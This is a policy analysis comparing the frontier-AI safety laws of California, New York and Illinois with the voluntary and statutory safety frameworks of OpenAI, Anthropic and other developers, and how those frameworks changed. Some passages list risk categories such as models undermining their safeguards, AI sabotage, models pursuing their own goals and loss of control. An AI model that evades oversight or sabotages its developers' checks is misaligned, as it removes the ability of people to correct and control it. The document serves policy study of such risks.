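Illinois's legislature gave SB 315 final approval on 29 May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Pritzker said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework subjects as the California and New York laws, with California's softer word "approaches". It takes the disclosure statement, ownership thresholds, fees and $1 million and $3 million penalties from New York. It also repeats what looks like a drafting error in the New York law, since both set a daily penalty for operating a "large frontier model" without registering but neither defines the term. Illinois requires renewal every year, while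 New York requires it every two years.

Illinois's main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that neither California nor New York law has an equivalent, though New York's abandoned draft did. Illinois's drafters probably worked from that draft, since the two clauses share much of their wording, including the 90 days before the duty applies to a newly covered company. The Daily Herald reports that later amendments to the Illinois bill clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information, addressing concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and a group called Secure AI.

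Illinois also requires large developers to make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, so that claims about models are easier to verify. This should help researchers collect and compare reports, although companies can still choose different tests. Illinois protects whistleblowers, as California does. Illinois's emergency management agency receives the reports and can prescribe the form of the disclosure statement, but the act doesn't give it a general rulemaking power like DIGIT's.

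Published summaries disagree about when all this begins. The Daily Herald reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, while The Paypers describes the whole law as taking effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives separate start dates for only three of a developer's duties:

- **Registration** starts on 1 January 2027.
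- **The framework** becomes compulsory on 1 January 2028.
- **The audit** duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later.

The Illinois act sets no start date for a developer's other duties and no general effective date. Under the state's default rule, a bill that passes before June without naming a date takes effect the following 1 January, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists the effective date as 1 January 2027. The requirements for transparency reports, incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower protections therefore all begin on that date.

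Throughout 2027, Illinois will require a large developer's transparency report to summarise the assessments made under the developer's framework, but it won't yet require the developer to have a framework. Companies that already comply with California's law will have one to use.

### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
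| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Over $500 million in revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Responsible agency | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
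| Registration and ownership disclosure | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Funding | No fee on developers | Large developers share the cost | Large developers share the cost |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for not registering | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |
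| Whistleblower protection | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the million-dollar penalties, but New York's DIGIT and the Illinois agency can impose the daily penalties themselves.

### Do three laws make a national standard?

Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three laws amount to a national standard in practice. But the law firm Wiley, in its alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls New York's RAISE Act "another unique state standard", largely because of its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. A company that sells everywhere can test the two views by listing everything the laws would require of it in 2028, when all the duties apply.

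A developer covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws could publish one framework, written with the detail New York requires, and one transparency report per model, with the summaries in Illinois's machine-readable format. If it reported every incident within the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, it would also meet California's 15-day deadline. It would still have to register and pay fees in two states, send its internal-use summaries to three agencies, hire an auditor for Illinois, and follow the whistleblower rules of both California and Illinois.

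Despite the differences listed here, a company can comply with each state's law by following the strictest rule on each point and filing some extra paperwork. Davis Wright Tremaine is therefore right about the public documents. The Illinois audit may also have effects outside Illinois, since the auditor will probably check the same framework that the company publishes for readers in the other 49 states.

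The three laws could still become more different. DIGIT can add requirements that California and Illinois don't have, and the three states' attorneys general may disagree about what counts as meaningful human oversight or a material change. The laws already differ on when some duties begin. California and New York cover a company that has started training a model and intends to pass 10^26 operations. Illinois's definition doesn't mention intent, so a company could argue that Illinois doesn't cover it until the model passes the threshold. California and Illinois also bar cities from regulating in this area, but New York's RAISE Act does not.

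The two laws also treat a future federal law differently. New York may let a company follow equivalent federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the federal rules also required independent audits. A federal law with strict incident reporting but no audits could therefore relieve a company of some duties in New York but none in Illinois.

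All three states could also penalise a company for the same defective framework. The combined maximum would be $3 million for a first violation in each state and $7 million for repeat violations ($1 million in California and $3 million each in New York and Illinois).

Enforcement isn't national. People in Texas can read a company's framework, but the Texas attorney general can't sue under any of these laws and has no right to the confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending those reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal looks feasible in New York, where the statute lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. Illinois's law lists its own officials and the federal government as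 possible recipients of incident reports, but not other states.

Only California, New York and Illinois appear to have had comparable laws by December 2026. An article in The Paypers, published after New York opened its registration portal that autumn, listed only California and Illinois as having similar frameworks, but it was about New York and didn't survey every legislature.

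## Do the laws demand more than companies had already promised?

Companies had already promised most of what the three state laws make them write down, and in some respects much more. Several voluntary frameworks required companies to put safeguards in place before releasing a dangerous model, or to stop developing it, and none of the laws requires either. The laws do require more disclosure and incident reporting than the frameworks did. They also penalize companies for breaking their frameworks, which previously risked little more than embarrassment.

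The five leading American developers all had frameworks when Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Meta's dated from February that year, OpenAI's from April, Anthropic's from May and xAI's from August. Google DeepMind had published the third version of its framework only a week earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared these five frameworks with those of seven other companies. It also counted six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had promised a framework and never published one.

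### How OpenAI's framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a procedure for deciding whether a model is dangerous enough to need special safeguards, and whether those safeguards are good enough for the model to be released. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to harm on that scale and staff can measure it. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three kinds of capability qualified in April 2025, and OpenAI set two thresholds for each.

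| Capability | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
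| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that reaches High in any category needs tighter security. If the category is biology or cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A model at High in cybersecurity needs further safeguards, against the model itself acting harmfully, before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

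OpenAI had set no such thresholds for five other risks it was still studying, including nuclear and radiological weapons and the possibility that a model might undermine the safeguards placed on it. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would deal with that risk in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

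If OpenAI has a new model that seems unusually good at biology, staff first run automated tests covering five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to its release. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, along with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest the model has reached a threshold, but it treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

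The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders. The test score informs the group's decision but doesn't determine it. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it hasn't, or ask for deeper testing, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

If the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. For each way misuse could cause severe harm, staff have to support at least one of three claims: that users won't be able to extract dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

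The advisory group then recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can reject the recommendation or act without waiting for one. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. For major releases, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead.

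This procedure leads to one judgement, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". A chief executive who overruled the advisory group and accepted the remaining risk would arguably be following the framework. This matters under SB 53, which penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for making a bad decision under it.

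OpenAI's promise to halt further development of any model that reached a Critical capability looks much firmer, but the halt would last only until the company had specified the safeguards and security controls such a model would need. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet specified them. The company had no Critical model at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one, so it could end a halt, or avoid one, by writing those specifications. It would still have to judge that it had sufficiently reduced the risk during development.

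An exception for competition also allowed OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and remain more protective than the other developer.

### The frameworks beside the law

The table compares SB 53 with what the five companies had promised by September 2025. The entries for companies other than OpenAI rely on the account by Stelling and colleagues.

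| Element | SB 53 | Voluntary frameworks, September 2025 | Which went further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk categories | Four kinds of weapon, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, and loss of control; more than 50 casualties or $1 billion | OpenAI tracked biology and chemistry, cyber and self-improvement; Google DeepMind also covered manipulation | Law on the scale of harm, companies on some subjects |
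| Capability thresholds | Describe how the company sets and tests them | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had set their own; xAI had removed specific ones from its draft | Most companies |
| Required safeguards | Describe them; no minimum | OpenAI and Anthropic required stronger protection as capabilities rose | Companies |
| Halting work | No requirement | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop in some circumstances; xAI "may" shut a system down | **Companies** |
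| Internal use | Describe how the company manages the risk; send summaries to the state | OpenAI covered some agents used only internally | Law |
| Outside evaluation | Describe any use of it; report how far outsiders were involved | Anthropic promised roughly annual compliance reviews; OpenAI promised outside tests if it thought them warranted and feasible | Anthropic |
| Governance | Describe internal arrangements | Anthropic had a responsible executive and an outside trust; OpenAI had an advisory group and a board committee | Anthropic and OpenAI |
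| Incident reporting | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Some promises to inform governments about dangerous capabilities | **Law** |
| Changing the policy | Publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Companies could change their policies without giving reasons | **Law** |

SB 53's requirements on thresholds and mitigations mostly match existing practice. OpenAI's procedure already included the steps that the law requires a framework to describe: setting thresholds, testing models against them, applying safeguards, and reviewing the test results and safeguards before release. A company with a similar framework could meet much of the law without changing the document.

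SB 53 is more demanding about the scale of harm. An attack that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under the law but would fall below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. xAI's threshold for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, was also higher than the law's on casualties. The difference may matter less in practice, because OpenAI's biological threshold depends on whether a model could help a novice make a known weapon, and such a model could contribute to small attacks as well as large ones. The gap is clearer for nuclear and radiological weapons, which SB 53 covers and for which OpenAI had no thresholds.

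Publication was also less consistent before the law. Google DeepMind had not committed to publishing test results, and only "aimed" to inform governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed a material risk to public safety. xAI promised to share its results, but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a short document that usually contains them. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their test results by the day they release a new frontier model.

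The rule about explaining changes responds to something companies were already doing, which was changing their frameworks without clearly saying why. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds, replaced "would" with "may" in several promises, and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. xAI may have had good reasons, such as finding that the thresholds were badly chosen, but it didn't clearly justify the changes.

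Google DeepMind made similar changes in its September revision. The previous version defined one dangerous capability partly by an example, a doubling of the pace of AI progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also no longer named the three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and it allowed the company to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors had already released.

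Under California's law, a large frontier developer could still make all of these changes. If a change was material, the developer would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for a good justification and no official has to approve it. Publishing the justification would at least let outsiders criticise the developer's stated reason.

Companies had promised much more than SB 53 requires on several other points. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't protect them adequately, and to repeat its tests at set intervals of time and computing power. It also promised outside reviews of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether the procedures worked. SB 53 requires no such review, but Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

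Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, contracts that forbid criticism of a company, in a way that might discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The promise covered former employees and job candidates. SB 53's whistleblower provisions are narrower. They protect employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report to certain managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities.

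These extra promises become enforceable if a company includes them in the framework that SB 53 requires, because the company must comply with the whole document. The law therefore imposes more obligations on companies with strong frameworks than on those with weak ones, which also gives companies with strong frameworks more reason to cut them back.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and co-authors, of the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much the frameworks committed companies to do. They turned practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 criteria, grouped under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (applying and monitoring safeguards), and governance.

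Each framework received one of seven marks on each criterion, from 0 per cent for no mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary commitment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Two researchers divided the initial scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 marks for consistency. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave the four headings equal weight in the overall score.

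The twelve frameworks scored between 8 per cent (the Canadian company Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
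| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| **Best mark on every criterion, combined** | **54%** | **47%** | **39%** | **54%** | **75%** |

The bottom row describes a hypothetical company that copied the best existing commitment on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so the low marks can't all be due to a young industry not knowing what to write. This argument is strongest for governance, where companies could borrow board risk committees and internal audits from banking, and weaker for risk analysis, where even the hypothetical company scored only 39 per cent and some of the necessary methods may not exist yet.

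A difference of a few points between companies probably means little. The marks involve judgement, and the researchers scored what each document promised, not whether the promises were good or the company kept them. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of safety practices, put Google DeepMind far ahead. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24 per cent.

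A framework can score low and still be legal. California's SB 53 requires companies to describe their approach to ten subjects, and Stelling and co-authors measured the frameworks against a much higher standard. xAI, for example, got zero for its security measures because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". SB 53 requires a description of how the company secures its unreleased model weights, and xAI could argue that its sentence describes an approach, however briefly. The argument would be weaker in New York, where the framework must go into detail.

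The low scores are more worrying for enforcement. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse. Suppose a company promised in its framework that attempts to trick its model into giving dangerous help would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. If the company's own tests found a rate of 3 per cent and it released the model anyway, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. If the company had promised only "robust" safeguards, it could say that 3 per cent was robust, and the state would need experts to argue otherwise.

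Stelling and co-authors concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold those companies to account. This is a serious problem for laws that depend on the frameworks for accountability.

The scores can't show whether SB 53 has since improved the frameworks. A 2026 revision of the study mentions Anthropic's later policy but still scores the one from May 2025. SaferAI's 2024 ratings aren't a comparable baseline either, because they covered all of a company's public documents and not just its framework. A fair test would apply the same 65 criteria to frameworks published since January 2026.

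### The European code

Even if the scores rose, it would be hard to credit California's law, because the European Union had started asking for similar documents first. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice appeared in July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53. The Code is voluntary, but developers of the most powerful models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). Developers that don't sign the Code have to show compliance another way.

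The two sets of rules cover many of the same companies. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations, according to DLA Piper (2025). California's threshold is ten times as high, so a company that offers a model above it in Europe will normally face the European duties too.

The safety chapter of the Code prescribes parts of the framework that SB 53 leaves to the company. It requires tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the company's models haven't yet reached. The company must estimate when its models might pass the highest tier, so that the authorities have time to prepare. It must also name the points in a model's development that will trigger further tests, such as a certain amount of training.

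Besides weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, the Code also covers harmful manipulation of people, which isn't on California's list. Some of its deadlines for reporting incidents are shorter. Companies have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach, compared with California's usual 15. However, SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks, whereas under the Code they submit them to the EU's AI Office.

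Some changes to a company's framework would therefore be better evidence than others of which law caused them. If a company set a clearer threshold for biological weapons in 2026, either law could have prompted it, or the company might have learned more about the risk. A new section on manipulation would suggest European influence. A published justification for weakening a promise would be better evidence of California's influence, because SB 53 specifically requires one and companies had seldom offered one before.

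## How have companies changed their frameworks since the laws passed?

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to California's SB 53 by writing a new compliance document and keeping their older, voluntary framework. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its voluntary framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't make its models safe enough. The law allowed this, and would also have allowed the company to drop such a pledge from the compliance document if it published the new text and a reason for the change.

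These are only two of the large developers, and their actions don't show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft or Amazon did the same.

### The rule on changing a framework

California's code, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large frontier developer to review its statutory framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) summarises the yearly duty as one to review and update the framework, which is slightly too strong, because a company that reviews its framework each year and decides that nothing needs to change has complied.

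Under this rule, a company can weaken its framework and would then have to follow only the weaker version. The law requires an explanation for "material" changes but doesn't define the term, so the company makes the first judgement about whether a change needs explaining. It also doesn't have to list what it changed or keep the old version online, so a reader who wants to compare the two may need to have saved a copy.

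The 30 days allowed for publishing a change also let a company release a model before the public knows the rule has changed. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to double the test score at which it treats a model as dangerous. On 10 March it releases a model that would have counted as dangerous under the old score, and on 31 March it publishes the change. It has met the deadline, but for a month the public could read only the old rule. SB 53 doesn't specify which version governed the release. Readers might notice the discrepancy in the transparency report due on 10 March, if the company summarised its results in enough detail.

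### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its statutory framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply.

In its announcement, Anthropic says the framework covers cyberattacks, the four kinds of weapon in the law's definition, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control. The framework sorts models into tiers for each risk and describes how the company applies safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic calls much of this an evolution of practices it had followed for years. By the company's own account, then, the framework changed its required disclosures more than its practices.

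Anthropic announced that it would use a new document to comply with SB 53 and other regulation, rather than its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy, which dates from 2023 and contains thresholds and a pledge to pause, would remain voluntary.

The same Anthropic announcement praised SB 53 for preventing companies from "quietly" abandoning transparency practices, such as publishing frameworks and test results, as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic has kept up those practices, but about ten weeks after the announcement it dropped its pledge to pause, which concerned its conduct rather than transparency.

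### The end of the pause pledge

The pledge to pause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when SB 53 passed, was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

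Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the safeguards the company plans to apply whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to adopt alone. For example, if a model could help somebody with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, Anthropic will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections. The policy now only recommends security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model's weights.

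Anthropic still promises to delay development of "highly capable" models in two situations. Its policy defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if the company has a clear lead over every competitor and can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them. Neither promise applies when Anthropic has no clear lead and some of those competitors lack strong safety measures, which is probably when outsiders would most want a developer to stop.

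Anthropic also removed a lower threshold that its models were approaching. It applied to any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the company removed both the threshold and the requirement for a written explanation.

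The old threshold would have forced a decision fairly soon, and Anthropic replaced it with one that was further off. It may have had innocent reasons for the change. It had found its thresholds hard to apply, and it had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than the earlier Claude Opus 4.5.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish two new kinds of documents. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic must submit a Risk Report to outside reviewers if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out a lot. The second document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals on which the company grades its own progress, though it doesn't treat them as hard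 commitments.

Williams and Freund first viewed Anthropic's change negatively, but became more positive because Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing safeguard and because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that Anthropic would be judging its own work, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything in return. The blogger thezvi was more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments.

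Both assessments have some merit for somebody trying to hold Anthropic to account. A candid Risk Report reveals more about a decision than the old policy did. But if the company concludes that the risk is high and goes ahead anyway, it may not have broken any promise.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, mostly in small ways. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in situations the policy didn't cover. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which commits it to very little. A more substantial change later in April allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

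Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework requires the company to disclose each redaction in the public version of a Risk Report. But Anthropic no longer has to give the fully unredacted report to all staff with ordinary clearance, only to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to circulate widely. Anthropic had earlier said that staff who read the full report could object if the public version left out too much.

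### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) doesn't explain which document it had relied on until then. It may have relied on its Preparedness Framework, which was already public.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's statutory framework in California and the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice. OpenAI says it designed the document to meet "the baseline legal requirements" of such laws, and that the Preparedness Framework will continue to define the company's own approach, including where that approach goes beyond those requirements. The two documents differ on several points.

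| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| Biology and cybersecurity | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3, in very similar words |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No thresholds | In scope, but still no thresholds |
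| Manipulation of people | OpenAI had dropped persuasion | In scope, but no settled tiers |
| Releasing a model | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | No release while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
| Halting development | Promised at Critical, until OpenAI specifies the necessary safeguards | **No express promise** |
| Relaxing safeguards if a rival has | Allowed, with conditions | Not mentioned |

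The smaller scale of harm brings OpenAI closer to SB 53 but may not change much. The tiers for biology and cybersecurity describe almost the same capabilities as the old thresholds, so a model that needed no special safeguards under the Preparedness Framework probably needs none under the new document. OpenAI mentions only "fatalities", whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack that badly injured 60 people and killed none would be a catastrophe under the law but not under OpenAI's wording. This may just be loose drafting, because OpenAI adopts the statutory definition elsewhere in the document.

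On nuclear weapons, the new framework gives outsiders an explanation they might not otherwise have had, and one they can challenge even if they find it unsatisfying. OpenAI writes that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that the materials are hard to obtain, and that it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

OpenAI's framework seems to have limited coverage of internal use. OpenAI applies it to released models and, "in some cases", to models used internally, where the risk it addresses is that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general, so an engineer's misuse of an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack might fall under the law but outside OpenAI's wording. Much of the framework is also tentative. For example, OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts.

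OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its safety framework and decides which ones are necessary, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sees the material ones. OpenAI will publish the material changes and its reasons for them in a log within 30 days. This closely follows California's SB 53, and the log is a useful addition because the law doesn't require a company to list what it changed.

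### Two documents, one of them enforceable

SB 53 requires Anthropic and OpenAI to comply with their statutory frameworks. Each company has named the document that serves as its framework, so the law probably doesn't require them to keep the promises in their other policies.

Suppose a company writes in its statutory framework that it will apply "appropriate" safeguards before it releases a dangerous model. In its voluntary policy, it promises that outside experts will first spend 1,000 hours trying to break those safeguards, but it releases the model after 400. If the 1,000-hour promise were in the statutory framework, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Because the promise is only in the voluntary policy, the company could say that 400 hours was appropriate and the rest was voluntary.

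The attorney general could counter that SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, which a detailed voluntary policy seems to fit. Anthropic anticipated something like this in a footnote to version 3.0 of its policy, where it explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not in the sense of any statute, and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate documents. That makes it harder to treat the voluntary policy as the framework the law requires.

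OpenAI may be more exposed legally. It writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its statutory framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs releases. A lawyer could argue that this makes at least that appendix part of the statutory framework.

SB 53 also covers voluntary policies in part, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. But a sincere promise that a company later broke may not have been false when the company made it.

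The companies present the division as a way to aim higher than the law requires. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to reflect what it considers best practice, even where regulators require something different. OpenAI adds the practical reason that its Preparedness Framework can use its own definitions and cover models below the legal compute threshold. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, similarly treats the three state laws as steps towards a common baseline.

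Keeping the legal document separate from the voluntary safety policy arguably protects ambitious promises. If every sentence in the policy could lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers would cut the promises that were hardest to keep. With separate documents, the company can experiment in the voluntary one, set itself difficult goals, and admit when it has missed them.

The less generous reading is that the companies have moved their strongest promises out of the law's reach. Senator Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to codify what companies had already volunteered. But if a company can satisfy the law with a second, more cautiously worded document, the state enforces that one, and the original promises remain as voluntary as they were in 2024. For example, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities, but its statutory framework provides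 only that OpenAI may approve further development when the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause even though the pledge was in its voluntary policy, where lawyers had less reason to cut it. Keeping a promise out of a legally required framework therefore doesn't necessarily preserve it. But the law wouldn't have prevented the change either. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's statutory framework, the company would have had to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published both on the day the change took effect.

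A single document would have mattered only if Anthropic had broken the pledge before changing it. The law can make a company keep a promise or openly withdraw it, but when a company has two documents, this applies only to the promises in one of them. This is still a real loss, because a company under pressure to release a model might keep a promise to avoid the embarrassment of openly withdrawing it. But the loss is smaller than the less generous reading suggests.

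### What caused the changes

A company may rewrite its framework after a law passes for reasons that have little to do with the law. The table lists the reasons given in company statements and press reports. It includes OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, a change in what the company did rather than what it published.

| Change | Reasons given | What changed |
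| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | SB 53 and other regulation | Disclosure |
| Anthropic's pause pledge dropped, February 2026 | Competition, slow government action, ambiguous tests | A promise about future conduct |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap, February 2026 | Experience with an earlier report; its own proposals for legislation | Disclosure, and some new projects |
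| OpenAI's governance framework, May 2026 | California and European law | Disclosure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Internal safety tests | **Conduct** |

State law was clearly at least part of the reason for the two new compliance documents, since both companies say they wrote them to meet legal requirements. In OpenAI's document, California's influence can be separated from Europe's. The threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion comes from SB 53. The section on manipulation almost certainly comes from the European Code, because California's law doesn't cover manipulation. European rules also explain OpenAI's promise to consider every six months whether the safety report on a leading model needs updating.

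The loss of the pause pledge is harder to connect to SB 53. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for it. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but longer laboratory studies gave ambiguous results and took so long that newer models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards its policy would eventually require looked impossible for one company to achieve alone.

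Press reports cite competition as the main reason for Anthropic's changes. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Anthropic mentions SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in its explanation, but as successes that its earlier policy had helped bring about.

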